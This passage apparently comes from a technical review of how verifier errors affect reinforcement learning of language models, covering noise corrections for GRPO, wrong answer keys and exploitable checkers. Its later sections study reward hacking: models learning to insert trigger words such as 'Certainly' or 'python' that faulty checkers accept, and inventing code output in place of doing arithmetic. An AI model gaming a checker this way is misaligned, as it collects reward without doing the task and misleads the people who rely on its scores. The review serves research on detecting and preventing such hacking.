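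The estimate breaks down when a small group's acceptance rate is too high or too low for the assumed error rates. If AceMath-7B-RM, with its FPR of 2.0% and FNR of 39.2%, accepts four of five responses, r̄ is 1.33, an impossible pass rate, and Z is negative. The method then replaces Z with a small positive number ε, and dividing by √ε can make the advantages very large. On a question that the model always solves, 27% of groups of five would have exactly four acceptances. The largest penalty in such a group goes to the correct response that the checker rejected. At an FPR of 30% and an FNR of 40%, the method replaces Z with ε in groups with one or four acceptances, which make up about a third of all groups at a 50% pass rate.

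Even when Z is positive, its square root only approximates the clean standard deviation. Plesner and colleagues point out that GRPO normalizes each group's actual rewards separately, so the expected advantage generally differs from the advantage computed from expected rewards. Their reward also has a third level, a penalty of −0.25 for a response without code. If a correction changes the other two rewards but not this penalty, dividing by the standard deviation no longer cancels the correction. At an FPR of 40% and an FNR of 50%, for example, the backward correction would give a rejected program a reward of −4, far lower than the reward for submitting no program, even though wrong programs would receive zero on average.

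*Audit Where Hacks Pay* (2026) describes the same problem for a different kind of correction. A stronger verifier rechecks a random share of responses, and each resulting change in reward is divided by that share to account for the responses that were not rechecked. The correction is unbiased until GRPO divides by the standard deviation. In a group of eight, a response with a very large negative reward gets an advantage of only about −2.5, while the other seven, including wrongly rewarded ones that were not rechecked, each get about +0.35.

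In a group with four wrongly rewarded responses and four failures, this method left a net push of +0.016 on the wrongly rewarded ones. Rechecking every response gave −0.468, and rechecking none gave +0.468. *Audit Where Hacks Pay* solves this by rechecking entire groups, normalizing, and only then scaling up the change in the advantages.

### More variance and wrong estimates

The backward correction enlarges errors along with the signal. At an FPR of 40% and an FNR of 50%, J is 0.1, so an acceptance becomes +6 and a rejection becomes −4. At a 50% pass rate, the corrected reward then has a variance of 24.75, which is 99 times that of a clean reward. At an FPR of 10% and an FNR of 20%, the variance is only about twice the clean value. The forward weights do not enlarge errors this way because they always differ by 1, and Cai and colleagues report that the forward correction converges faster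 and stays stable under heavier noise. But its average signal is also multiplied by J. Once both methods subtract the group mean, they have the same ratio of signal to scatter as uncorrected rewards.

Wrong estimates of the error rates bias the corrected reward. Suppose the true FPR is 10% and the true FNR is 30%, so J = 0.6, but the researchers estimate 20% and 40%, which gives an estimated J of 0.4. Then:

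- An acceptance becomes (1 − 0.2)/0.4 = 2, and a rejection becomes −0.2/0.4 = −0.5.
- A correct response earns 0.7 × 2 − 0.3 × 0.5 = 1.25 on average, instead of 1.
- A wrong response earns 0.1 × 2 − 0.9 × 0.5 = −0.25 on average, instead of 0.

The gap between correct and wrong responses is 1.5 instead of 1. Subtracting the group mean removes the shared shift of −0.25, so the only error left in Dr. GRPO is that the reward term is 50% too large. In general, misestimating J multiplies that term by the true J divided by the estimated J, so it reverses the average update only if the estimate has the wrong sign.

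When J is small, its estimate may have the wrong sign. *Noise-corrected GRPO* estimated the error rates on GSM8K from 747 correct and 747 wrong answers. The paper's bound puts the resulting estimate within 0.108 of J with 95% confidence. For a reward model with J = 0.46, the reward term would be between 0.81 and 1.31 times its proper size, which is tolerable. At J = 0.1, the bound for the same sample size would not rule out a negative estimate. Estimating J to within 10% of its value would take about 1,800 answers of each kind at J = 0.7, and about 88,000 of each at J = 0.1. The bound is conservative, but GSM8K has only 7,473 training problems.

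### Gains with injected errors

*Noise-corrected GRPO* first tested the correction on injected errors with known rates. It trained models for ten passes through the data, using AdamW, groups of five, β = 0.01 and no ratio clipping. The table gives final accuracy on GSM8K under Dr. GRPO, scored with the true answers.

| FPR and FNR | J | Qwen3-0.6B, uncorrected | Qwen3-0.6B, corrected | Llama-3.2-1B, uncorrected | Llama-3.2-1B, corrected |
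|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | 74.3% | not needed | 65.7% | not needed |
| 5% and 15% | 0.8 | 71.1% | 71.8% | 60.1% | 70.6% |
| 10% and 20% | 0.7 | 69.4% | 71.2% | 59.8% | 71.0% |
| 20% and 30% | 0.5 | 65.9% | 70.6% | 53.0% | 68.5% |
| 30% and 40% | 0.3 | 62.2% | 68.3% | 50.2% | 54.7% |
| 40% and 50% | 0.1 | 48.4% | 56.3% | 35.0% | 38.5% |

The largest loss without correction was 30.7 points, for Llama-3.2-1B at J = 0.1. The smallest was 0.2 points, for Llama-3.2-3B trained and tested on MATH, a set of competition problems, at J = 0.3. With the same noise on MATH, the larger Qwen3-4B fell from 52.2% to 24.9%, and the correction raised it only to 31.6%. Under heavy noise, corrected accuracy stayed below the noise-free level in most cases, as expected, because the correction restores the average update but not the lost information.

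The results for Llama-3.2-1B under light noise are harder to explain. At J = 0.8, the correction multiplies the reward term by only 1.25. With Adam, that is about the same as lowering β from 0.01 to 0.008, yet accuracy rose by 10.4 points. Three of the corrected runs also beat the clean run, by 2.8 to 5.4 points. *Noise-corrected GRPO* suggests that the correction may act as a regularizer. But the corrected update has the same mean as the clean one and higher variance, so any advantage over the clean run must come from that added variance or from chance.

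Each setting has a single run, so chance could account for differences of several points. The experiments with ordinary GRPO happen to provide a measure of this variation, because they include the plain backward correction, which GRPO's normalization cancels. Runs with that correction should match the uncorrected ones apart from implementation details.

| Source of errors (Qwen3-0.6B, GSM8K) | Uncorrected | Plain correction, cancelled by GRPO | Correction with √Z |
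|---|---|---|---|
| Injected, FPR 20% and FNR 10% | 75.7% | 75.4% | 77.9% |
| Reward model based on Llama 3.1 8B | 76.5% | 72.8% | 79.1% |
| AceMath-7B-RM | 72.4% | 73.1% | 75.2% |

In the second row, two equivalent methods differ by 3.7 points. *Noise-corrected GRPO* interprets this drop as evidence that correcting only the mean hurts performance, but its own algebra implies that this correction changes nothing. The √Z version gained 2.2 to 2.8 points over the uncorrected runs, which is less than the 3.7-point difference between the equivalent methods. It scored highest all three times, so the adjustment may well help, but repeated runs would have to confirm it.

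In the Dr. GRPO experiments, the corrected run beat the uncorrected one in all 22 comparisons, across injected errors and real reward models, so chance is an unlikely explanation for the results as a whole. Multiplying the reward term by 1/J therefore probably helps in this set-up. One possible reason is that it weakens the KL penalty relative to the reward term. Another is that each gradient's norm is capped at 1 before Adam rescales it, so a larger reward term can change how much different batches contribute.

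Neither explanation requires knowing the error rates. Useful controls would be an uncorrected run with β lowered to Jβ and a run that divides by a deliberately wrong J. If the wrong J worked just as well, the benefit would come from the larger reward term and not from an accurate correction.

### The effect of restoring clipping

In a shorter test, *Noise-corrected GRPO* trained Llama-3.2-1B on GSM8K for 50 steps with different clipping ranges. The table compares no clipping with the standard range of 0.2 in both directions.

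| FPR and FNR | No clipping, uncorrected | No clipping, corrected | Clipping, uncorrected | Clipping, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% and 20% | 51.3% | 58.0% | 57.0% | 61.0% |
| 20% and 30% | 47.0% | 52.8% | 53.8% | 58.8% |
| 30% and 40% | 41.8% | 47.4% | 48.5% | 56.2% |

Clipping alone added 5.7 to 6.8 points, about as much as the correction alone. The losses of up to 30.7 points in the longer runs without the correction therefore probably overstate how much noise usually harms GRPO.

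The correction still added 4.0 to 7.7 points on top of standard clipping. With a much tighter clipping range, 0.1 downwards and 0.15 upwards, it added about one point at the two lower noise levels and lowered the score by 1.2 points at the highest. Uncorrected runs with this tighter range ended below uncorrected runs without clipping at every noise level.

### Gains with real reward models

For real reward models, *Noise-corrected GRPO* estimated the error rates on 20% of the training data and trained on the rest. Under Dr. GRPO, the correction raised Qwen3-0.6B's accuracy on GSM8K by 2.3 points with either the Llama-based reward model or AceMath. Llama-3.2-1B gained 4.5 points with the Llama-based reward model and 6.7 with AceMath, the largest gain in mathematics outside the injected-error tests.

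The gains on APPS, a set of programming problems, were smaller. The reward model for code, RM-Mistral-7B, accepted 53% of wrong programs and rejected 23% of correct ones, so J was 0.24. Qwen3-0.6B improved from 9.0% to 10.5%. Llama-3.2-1B improved from 8.6% to 8.7%, or about five more problems out of 3,765.

### Error rates that differ between questions

A correction helps more when the error rates vary across questions. Suppose a checker has J = 0.9 on half the questions and J = 0.3 on the other half. Uncorrected Dr. GRPO cuts the second half's weight relative to the first to a third of what it would be if J were equal. Dividing each question's reward by its J restores the relative weights, which no single learning rate or KL coefficient can do.

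This requires an estimate of J for each question, or at least for each type of question. The theory in *Noise-corrected GRPO* allows the rates to depend on the question, but its experiments use one pair of rates for the whole dataset. In the example, a pooled J of 0.6 would change the weights from 0.9 and 0.3 to 1.5 and 0.5, which leaves the ratio at three to one. Restoring full weight to the unreliable questions also more than triples the scatter of their updates, so with a limited number of responses it may be better to leave them with less influence.

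Error rates can also depend on how the model writes its answer. Suppose a checker accepts every correct answer in one format and rejects every correct answer in another, and the model uses the two equally often. The FNR is 50%. If there are no false positives, the backward correction gives correct answers a reward of 2 in the accepted format and 0 in the other. The average for correct answers is 1, as the theory requires, but the correction doubles the incentive to use the accepted format. Once the model has switched to that format, the FNR is zero, and a correction still set for 50% makes the reward term twice as large as it should be.

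Updating the estimate as the model trains can avoid this last problem. Cai and colleagues use a small language model to recheck answers that the rule-based checker rejected. According to Gupta and Joshi, rechecking about 10% of rejections is enough to estimate the FNR. If a checker with no false positives accepts 400 of 1,000 responses, and the small model finds 6 correct answers among 60 of the 600 rejections, then about 60 rejected answers are correct and the FNR is about 60/460, or 13%. This figure is rough because it rests on only 60 rechecks, and a typical sampling error would put it anywhere from about 8% to 17%.

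Gupta and Joshi report that when false negatives depended on format, the forward correction reached a score of 31.2, against 20.4 without correction. With real checkers, the gain over the rule-based reward was only 1.2 to 2.8 points. Without a correction, injected errors also hurt performance outside mathematics, lowering Llama-3.2-3B's score on ARC-C, a set of school science questions, from 73.9 to 43.9.

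Gupta and Joshi note that the forward correction comes after GRPO's normalization, which would otherwise cancel it. If the group mean were subtracted after the forward weights were applied, the result would be identical to using uncorrected rewards and could not explain a gain of 10.8 points. The correction may help by reducing the penalty on rejected responses when the FNR is high, or by changing how much the updates vary. Repeating the training with a fixed, wrong FNR would show whether the estimate from the small verifier matters. In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang (2026) gave the forward correction the true noise rates, but it did not help with wrong answer keys taken from a model's own mistakes.

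## Training on wrong answer keys

A wrong answer key misgrades its question the same way every time the question comes up. Early results suggested that this does little harm. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Alibaba's mathematics model, on answer keys they believed were all wrong. Its accuracy on MATH-500 still rose by 24.1 points, against 29.1 points with correct keys. Zhu and Kang later found that many of the supposedly wrong keys were right.

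### Checking that the wrong answers are wrong

The keys were answers that Qwen2.5-Math-7B had given to problems in DeepScaleR, a mathematics dataset, and that a rule-based checker had marked wrong. Zhu and Kang read 20 of these answers and found that 8 were correct. Some problems had several valid answers, of which the original key listed only one. In other cases, the checker had missed a correct answer in unfamiliar notation.

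If a model is right half the time and the checker rejects all of its wrong answers and 10% of its correct ones, about 9% of the rejections are false negatives.

To build a cleaner set, Zhu and Kang asked GPT-5 Pro to list every valid answer to each problem and discarded any key that matched one. They used a symbolic checker for the comparison, then GPT-5 to catch matches the checker had missed. They reviewed samples of GPT-5's verdicts by hand and revised its instructions when they found mistakes. The last sample of 100 contained no mistakes, which puts the error rate below about 3% with 95% confidence. The process removed 16.4% of the keys and left 12,769 problems.

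If the true share were 16.4%, a sample of 20 would have only about a 1% chance of containing 8 or more correct answers. Some correct keys may therefore remain, though probably few, judging by the hand check.

### Results by noise rate

Zhu and Kang trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the cleaned set with GRPO, using 16 responses per question and no KL penalty, for three passes or about 600 steps. On MATH-500, the model trained with every key wrong scored 9.0 points lower than the one trained on correct keys. The gap was 10.0 points on AIME and 8.5 on AMC, another competition. Shao and colleagues found a gap of 5 points on MATH-500. The leaked correct keys probably explain much of the difference between the two experiments, but Zhu and Kang also chose their own batch size and learning rate.

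The average loss across the five tests (MATH-500 and two years each of AIME and AMC) grew from 1.5 points with 10% wrong keys to 9.8 points with 100%. Zhu and Kang conclude that no level of noise is safe. The trend is clear, but the small losses are uncertain because the models answered each problem only once and the two AIME exams have just 60 problems in total.

*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* reports more favourable results with similar keys, each the model's most frequent wrong answer to the question. Results stayed close to those from clean keys with up to 30% wrong keys, and Qwen models kept their gains in mathematics and science with up to 70%. The two findings are compatible if "close" allows for a loss of two or three points. Llama models did worse when 50% or more of the keys were wrong. On mathematics, Llama's training reward was almost the same at every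 noise level, which suggests that it learned wrong keys as easily as right ones. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) similarly found that keys taken from wrong majority answers helped Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500 but eventually harmed Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

Zhu and Kang's model, trained with every answer key wrong, still solved more problems on its first attempt than the untrained model. It scored about the same as, or slightly below, a model rewarded only for putting an answer in a box. But with several attempts per problem, it fell up to 6.1 points behind the untrained model, so training had narrowed the range of problems it could solve.

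The training records are consistent with this. The model earned 2.5 times as much reward from the wrong keys as from correct ones, because the wrong keys contained answers it already tended to give. With the wrong keys, its policy entropy was 9% lower on average than with correct keys, and its AIME responses were 932 tokens long instead of 1,343.

Random keys did far more damage. When Zhu and Kang used random whole numbers from 1 to 1,000, accuracy fell 6.7 to 27.8 points below that of the untrained model. The drop is surprising because the model could seldom match such a key. In a batch of 64 questions with 16 responses each, chance would produce about one rewarded response at most. But in GRPO, a single rewarded response among 16 gets an advantage of nearly 4, and an optimizer like Adam enlarges small gradients, so a few lucky guesses could determine the whole update. These keys also favour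 whole numbers over fractions and formulas on every question. Nobody has tested whether either effect caused the drop.

### How much harm one wrong key can do

The harm from a wrong key depends on how often the model gives the keyed answer. Yang and colleagues distinguish active keys, which the model can match, from inactive ones, but the difference is one of degree because a language model gives almost any text at least a tiny probability.

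Suppose a model answers a question correctly 40% of the time, makes one common error 30% of the time and one rare error 1% of the time. The other 29% of its responses contain various other errors. Multiplying an answer's share of the responses by its advantage gives the total push on that answer. With advantages that only subtract the mean reward, as in Dr. GRPO with large groups, the calculation for a key that contains the common error is:

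- The mean reward is 0.3.
- The common error gets 0.3 × (1 − 0.3) = +0.21.
- The correct answer gets 0.4 × (0 − 0.3) = −0.12.

| Answer in the key | Push on the correct answer | Push on the common error | Push on the rare error | Groups of eight with no update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | +0.240 | −0.120 | −0.004 | 2% |
| Common error | −0.120 | +0.210 | −0.003 | 6% |
| Rare error | −0.004 | −0.003 | +0.010 | 92% |

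When the answer key marks an error as correct, the push against the truly correct answer is 0.4 times that error's share. Marking the common error as correct therefore does 30 times as much harm as marking the rare one. GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which gives rare successes more weight and lowers the ratio to about 23 in groups of eight.

A rare error can become common if training keeps rewarding it, but this takes a long time. If nothing else affected the question, the rare error would take about 15 times as long to grow from 1% to 30% as the common error would to grow from 30% to 70%.

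Yang and colleagues tested both types on Qwen3-4B-Base with 800 problems and eight responses per problem. Their inactive keys were strings the model was unlikely to write. Each active key was a wrong answer the model had just given, so the key could change each time the problem returned. The table shows average accuracy on six mathematics tests, with and without their correction method, Online Label Refinement (OLR). The untrained model scored 24.8%.

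| Wrong keys | Inactive | Inactive with OLR | Active | Active with OLR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 44.5% | 44.9% | 38.2% | 44.0% |
| 30% | 38.7% | 44.4% | 37.0% | 38.7% |
| 50% | 36.1% | 44.9% | 35.5% | 41.9% |
| 70% | 36.8% | 38.9% | 35.0% | 37.2% |
| 90% | 36.2% | 37.4% | 21.7% | 25.1% |

Without OLR, active keys gave lower accuracy at every noise rate, but the difference was under two points at noise rates from 30% to 70%. On three tests outside mathematics, the difference was 5 to 8 points over the same range.

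Lost data does not easily explain the drop from 44.5% to 38.7% with inactive keys. The loss left 560 usable problems instead of 720, and *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* found that Qwen models gained almost as much in mathematics from 8 problems as from 2,048. Variation between runs may explain part of the drop.

At 90% active noise, the model ended below its starting point, whereas Zhu and Kang's model stayed above its starting point even when every key was wrong. This may be because, under active noise, the key changes to match the model's latest mistake. It can therefore reward almost any wrong answer, including nonsense that works equally well on every question, while a fixed key rewards only one particular mistake.

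### Why the improved algorithms did not help

Zhu and Kang tried five alternatives to GRPO with half the keys wrong: Dr. GRPO, DAPO, the forward correction (given the true noise rate), SAPO and TIS. DAPO discards unanimous groups and allows larger increases in a token's probability. SAPO replaces the hard clipping limit with a gradual one. TIS, which they combined with DAPO, corrects for small differences between the software that writes the responses and the software that trains the model.

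All five finished 3.1 to 7.3 points below GRPO trained on correct keys, and none beat GRPO trained on the same wrong keys by more than two points on every test. They also did not improve results when the model had multiple attempts. Bridgewater AIA Labs' *Noisy Data Breaks RLVR* (2026), a summary of the study, adds that the five did no better than a reward for format alone on AIME and AMC.

The forward and backward corrections assume that the checker's error rates depend only on whether a response is correct, and wrong keys violate this assumption. Suppose every question is like the example above, and half of them have the common error as their key. Across all questions, the checker rejects 50% of correct answers and accepts 25% of wrong ones, so J is 0.25. The backward correction turns an acceptance into a reward of 3 and a rejection into −1. Averaged over all questions, correct answers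 then earn 1 and wrong answers earn 0, as intended.

On a question with a wrong key, though, the common error earns 3 and the correct answer earns −1. The forward correction also favors the error, weighting it +0.5 and the correct answer −0.5. Both methods use only the checker's verdict and the overall error rates, so they can't distinguish a correct answer that matches a correct key from an error that matches a wrong one.

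DAPO's filter mostly removes wrong keys that do little harm. In the example, it would discard 92% of groups when the key is the rare error but only 6% when the key is the common error. The changes to clipping could hardly help, because Zhu and Kang made only one update per batch, before the probabilities had changed. So their experiment doesn't show whether better clipping would help with several updates per batch.

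### Replacing suspicious keys during training

OLR tries to find and replace the wrong keys. It relies on the early improvement that Yang and colleagues saw even on wrongly keyed questions, where the model's most common answer became correct more often. They attribute this to shared parameters. In their theory, the benefit outweighs the wrong keys as long as the share of wrong keys stays below

γG_c / (γG_c + G_n),

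where γ measures how much a correct update on one question helps another, and G_c and G_n are the average sizes of the advantages on correctly and wrongly keyed questions. If the advantages are equal and γ is 0.5, the limit is one third.

For the first few passes, OLR trains on the original keys and records the most common of the eight answers to each question. It then replaces a key with the current most common answer if that answer's share has been rising fast enough and it has ranked first more often than any other answer. More than 90% of the answers it selected were correct.

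Across the five noise rates, OLR raised average accuracy in mathematics by 3.6 points with inactive keys and 3.9 with active ones. The gain with active keys is less certain. With 50% active noise, accuracy was 35.5% without OLR and 41.9% when OLR required the share to rise by 0.05 per pass, but it was 35.4% with a threshold of 0.025 and 36.8% with 0.075. Starting the replacements two passes earlier or later also cut accuracy to 37.1%. Because such small changes removed most of the benefit, the 6.4-point gain is probably due partly to chance. On Qwen3-8B-Base, the gain with active keys was only 1.2 points. With inactive keys, however, OLR helped the 4B model at every setting tested.

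OLR also depends on the most common answer being right. *Understanding and Mitigating Spurious Signal Amplification in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sampled 64 answers per problem from Qwen2.5-3B. Very frequent answers were mostly correct and rare ones mostly wrong, but frequency was of little use in predicting whether the answers in between were correct. If training has already made the key's wrong answer the most common one, OLR will keep it. A revised version in *DE-Venus* (2026) replaces a key only if the new answer is reliable enough and has a better record than the current key by a set margin. This guards against hasty replacements but cannot recover a correct answer that the model has stopped giving.

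### Why random flips can be easier to tolerate

Models can learn well with 30% or 40% of their rewards flipped at random, which seems to conflict with Zhu and Kang's results. The same overall error rate can have quite different effects on individual questions, however. In the example with half the keys wrong, the checker misjudges 35% of all responses. Flipping 35% of rewards at random gives almost the same average push towards the correct answer:

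| Source of the errors | Push on the correct answer, first half of questions | Push on the correct answer, second half | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common error as the key for the second half | +0.24 | −0.12 | +0.06 |
| Random flips | +0.07 | +0.07 | +0.07 |

Longer training can make up for the weaker signal caused by random flips, because the rewards still push the model towards the correct answer on every question. When half the questions have wrong keys, longer training pushes the model further towards the wrong answers on those questions.

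This may matter little for other problems during a single pass. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026) compared the updates that different rewards would produce from the same responses in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*. They measured agreement with the correct update by a cosine, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means no relation. Flipping 20% of rewards at random left the cosine at about 1. Flipping the same share by a fixed rule, which targeted the longest correct and shortest wrong responses, reduced it to 0.29. When the rule flipped 31%, the update pointed slightly away from the correct direction.

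Wilson and colleagues also used the model's most common answer as the key. Where that answer is wrong, this resembles training the model on its own common errors. The cosine again stayed at about 1, because errors on different questions pushed in unrelated directions and cancelled out. In one batch, the most common answer was wrong on 76 questions, yet the combined update made correct answers more likely on 82% of them.

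They warn that errors may accumulate when training repeats the same questions, and Zhu and Kang's training curves are consistent with this. When every answer key was wrong, accuracy peaked around step 200, at the end of the first pass, and then fell. The model trained on correct keys kept improving until about step 600. The flip experiments by Lv and colleagues and by Plesner and colleagues could not produce this effect, because neither kept a question's rewards reversed from one pass to the next.

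At very high error rates, wrong keys can do less damage than random flips. In Rad and colleagues' experiment, random flips with a J of −0.1 destroyed almost all of the model's ability to write working programs. Zhu and Kang's wrong keys made J negative on any question where the model matched the key, yet their model still improved on its first attempts. This is probably because such flips reward every kind of failure, including unreadable output, whereas a wrong key requires a finished response with one specific answer, and much of the reasoning behind that answer may be sound.

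### Human errors in a database benchmark

Zhu and Kang also studied mistakes made by people. They used BIRD, a dataset for translating questions into SQL, the language of database queries. A program grades each response by comparing its query's results with those of a reference query. They found errors in 372 (62%) of 600 training examples. One researcher corrected each example and another checked the correction. Zhu and Kang then trained five open models, with 32 billion to 685 billion parameters, on the original and corrected versions for ten passes.

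Models trained on the original examples scored 5.7 to 12.1 points lower on a corrected test set. The forward correction, with its noise rate set to 62%, did not help consistently and left the models 5.1 to 16.3 points behind those trained on corrected data.

These losses show that correcting the data helps, but they do not show how the errors hurt performance. The models may have learned to reproduce the annotators' mistakes. Or they may rarely have matched the faulty queries, which would have left only 228 of the original 600 examples usable. Counting how often each model earned a reward on the 372 faulty examples would help distinguish the two explanations.

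## Errors the model can learn to trigger

A wrong answer key rewards a mistake on one question, but a checker that accepts every response containing a certain word lets the model earn the reward on all questions without solving any. Egashira and colleagues built checkers with loopholes of this kind. With some, the model improved less than usual, and with others, it lost nearly all its ability.

Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B were trained with DAPO for 500 steps on sums of three to six decimal numbers. Each step used 64 new questions, with four responses per question. The table gives pass@1 on another 500 questions.

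| What the checker gets wrong | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts half of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects half of correct answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects correct answers that use a displayed formula | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Rejects correct answers that do not use one | 85.1% | 84.6% |
| Accepts any answer within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
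| Accepts any response containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any response containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

When the checker accepted any response containing "Certainly", the models put the word at the start and then mostly did the sum correctly. Once nearly every response contains the word, all four responses to a question earn the same reward, so learning stops and accuracy stays where it is. Egashira and colleagues call this a plateau. A checker that accepted answers within 10% of the correct one had the same effect. For a correct answer of 79.637, it accepted anything from about 71.7 to 87.6, and by step 50 it was accepting almost every response.

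When the word "python" earned the reward, the models wrote code and then invented its output. For 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, which equals 79.637, one response reported −33.054. Writing code replaced doing the arithmetic, and accuracy collapsed. In Qwen2.5-Math, however, rewarding the same word raised accuracy. The pattern of plateaus and collapses held across three random seeds, under Dr. GRPO and in a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct never wrote "python" during training, so it never triggered the error and learned normally.

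Even the plateau scores may overstate how much arithmetic those models learned. The untrained Qwen model scores 20.6% at the sampling temperature used in training. At a lower temperature, which makes it favor more likely words, it scores 53.3%. Much of the rise to 64.3% during training could therefore come from more consistent output.

### When the loophole pays better than the sum

At the start of training, an ordinary response is right about 20% of the time, so it earns about 0.2 on average. A response containing "python" always earns 1, which ordinary responses could match only by being right every time.

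Egashira and colleagues also tried weaker loopholes, in which the checker accepted a triggering response only some of the time. If responses in the Python style are almost never right, they earn on average whatever share of them the checker accepts, and ordinary responses pay better once their accuracy passes that share:

- At 80%, the model has to get more than 80% of its sums right before arithmetic pays better. Clean training takes Qwen only slightly past that level. Its run began to collapse, started to recover after about step 100 and ended below the clean result.
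- At 50%, arithmetic pays better from 50% accuracy, which untrained Qwen already reaches at the lower temperature. The models did not exploit the loophole, and training was only slightly slower than with a perfect checker.

Gupta and Joshi instead attribute the second result to the trigger's "conditional advantage" being too low. But Egashira and colleagues compute that quantity from the true rewards, so it doesn't depend on how often the faulty checker accepts the trigger.

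### Predicting which triggers spread

The conditional advantage of a trigger is the average advantage, under a perfect checker, of the responses that contain it. In a group of eight responses with three correct, each correct response gets +1.29 and each wrong one gets −0.77. If the trigger appears in one correct and two wrong responses, its conditional advantage in that group is (1.29 − 2 × 0.77)/3, or about −0.08. A negative value means responses with the trigger tend to be worse than average.

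Egashira and colleagues tested whether this predicts the outcome by training about 60 models, each with a different three-token phrase as the loophole. The phrases appeared in 5% to 15% of the untrained OLMo model's responses. Frequent phrases with a negative conditional advantage tended to cause collapse, and phrases with a positive one tended to cause a plateau. Rare phrases with a negative value mostly disappeared.

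Gupta and Joshi summarize this as conditional advantage multiplied by initial frequency. By that formula, a common trigger with a weak link to wrong answers (12% of responses, conditional advantage −0.05) is as dangerous as a rare one with a strong link (3%, −0.20), since both products are −0.006. Egashira and colleagues name the two factors but do not multiply them, and the four phrases they describe in detail do not fit the formula.

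| Phrase | Initial frequency | Conditional advantage | Product | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | −0.017 | 2% |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | −0.008 | 89% |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | +0.011 | 72% |
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | +0.033 | 68% |

Doubling a small negative product turned a nearly clean result into a collapse, in which the model repeated its instructions instead of answering. The two phrases with positive products both ended below "let me verify". Frequency seems to work more like a threshold, with the model either picking up the habit early or first learning enough arithmetic that the habit no longer increases its reward.

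In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct against language-model judges that sometimes accept a lone "{" or the words "Thought process:" as a correct answer. They tested whether a pattern's exposure predicts which one the model exploits first. Exposure is the expected number of rewarded responses per step, calculated as the number of responses multiplied by the pattern's frequency and the judge's acceptance rate. In the 12 main runs where the model exploited at least one pattern, the first one it exploited always had the highest exposure, but had the highest acceptance rate in only six.

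Four further runs compared a common pattern with a rarer one that the judge accepted more often. The judge accepted the common pattern 61% or 69% of the time and the rare one 90% or 86%, but the model wrote the common one 3.6 to 5.6 times as often. With 256 responses per step, a pattern that appears in 4% of responses and is accepted 61% of the time earns an average of 256 × 0.04 × 0.61 = 6.2 rewards per step. One that appears in 1% and is accepted 90% of the time earns 2.3. The common pattern spread first in all four runs. In three of them, the rare one later replaced it, because once the common pattern fills a group, only a response with a better chance of acceptance has an above-average expected reward.

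Lyu and colleagues had to introduce these patterns by fine-tuning the model on examples of them. Before that, only 19 of 174,760 responses contained any of the 14 patterns, and models that weren't fine-tuned on the examples exploited none of the patterns in 300 steps. Exploitation occurred only on hard problems, which the model solved 17% of the time at first, and not on easy ones, which it solved 76% of the time. Lyu and colleagues attribute this to GRPO giving rare successes a larger advantage. Part of the reason may be that a pattern that works 61% of the time earns less reward than solving problems 76% of the time.

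In the keyword experiments, the checker always accepted the trigger, so exposure depended almost entirely on how often the trigger appeared. Exposure indicates how soon the model will find a loophole, and the conditional advantage indicates how accuracy will change afterwards.

### What J leaves out

Rad and colleagues assume that a checker's errors depend only on whether a response is correct. A checker that accepts any response containing a certain keyword breaks this assumption. If 2% of wrong responses contain the keyword at the start of training, FPR is 2%, FNR is zero and J is 0.98, which makes the checker look excellent. A checker that accepts half of all wrong answers at random has a J of only 0.5, yet Qwen reached 82.2% with it and could fall to 0.6% with the keyword checker.

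Remeasuring J during training would not fix the theory. This checker accepts every correct answer, so FNR stays at zero and J cannot fall below zero, even if every wrong response contains the keyword. The equation therefore predicts that accuracy will at worst stay flat, but it fell from about 20% to almost nothing. J averages over all wrong responses, so it does not reflect that those with the keyword earned as much reward as correct ones.

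The equation also treats each question separately, which probably matters more. Suppose 20% of responses to one question are correct, 5% are wrong but contain the keyword, and 75% are wrong without it. If this question were trained on in isolation, the correct share would grow about 1.8 times as fast, relative to its size, as the keyword share, because updates favour the more common of two rewarded kinds of response. In practice the keyword can still become dominant, because including it earns the reward on all 64 questions in a batch, while each sum needs its own answer.

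Reducing the checker's error rate can even make the trained model less accurate. Egashira and colleagues cut the band of accepted answers in half, so that the checker accepted near misses only above the right answer, or only below it. This checker made fewer mistakes, but the models trained with it ended up less accurate, especially OLMo. The right answer is the safest target when it lies in the middle of the band. But if the right answer is 79.6 and the checker accepts answers from there up to 87.6, the safest target is about 83.6, so the model learns to overestimate.

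Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, showed that developers generally can't detect errors that the verifier accepts using only what they can observe during training. Their correction needs separate audits of correctness.

### Rejecting correct answers by a rule

Systematic false negatives did much less harm. When the checker rejected correct answers that used a displayed formula, both models learned to avoid the format and finished within half a point of the clean run. The opposite rule, which rejected answers *without* one, lowered OLMo's score by about nine points but barely lowered Qwen's. Random false negatives at a 50% rate lowered OLMo's score even more.

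The model can't use these errors as a shortcut, because a wrong sum still earns no reward. When the checker rejected every answer in English, Qwen switched to Chinese, while OLMo inserted repeated English words that made the language-detection program misclassify its answers. Both models recovered, but later than with the formatting rule, because they first had to produce by chance a response that was correct and not classified as English.

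A model can learn to avoid a fault only if some answers escape it. If a checker rejects every answer to the questions in one subject, the model learns nothing from those questions. Two faults can also interact. When Egashira and colleagues combined the ban on English with the "Certainly" loophole and gave the ban priority, Qwen answered in Chinese and so stopped writing "Certainly". OLMo collapsed under the same combination.

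### Alternating with a perfect checker

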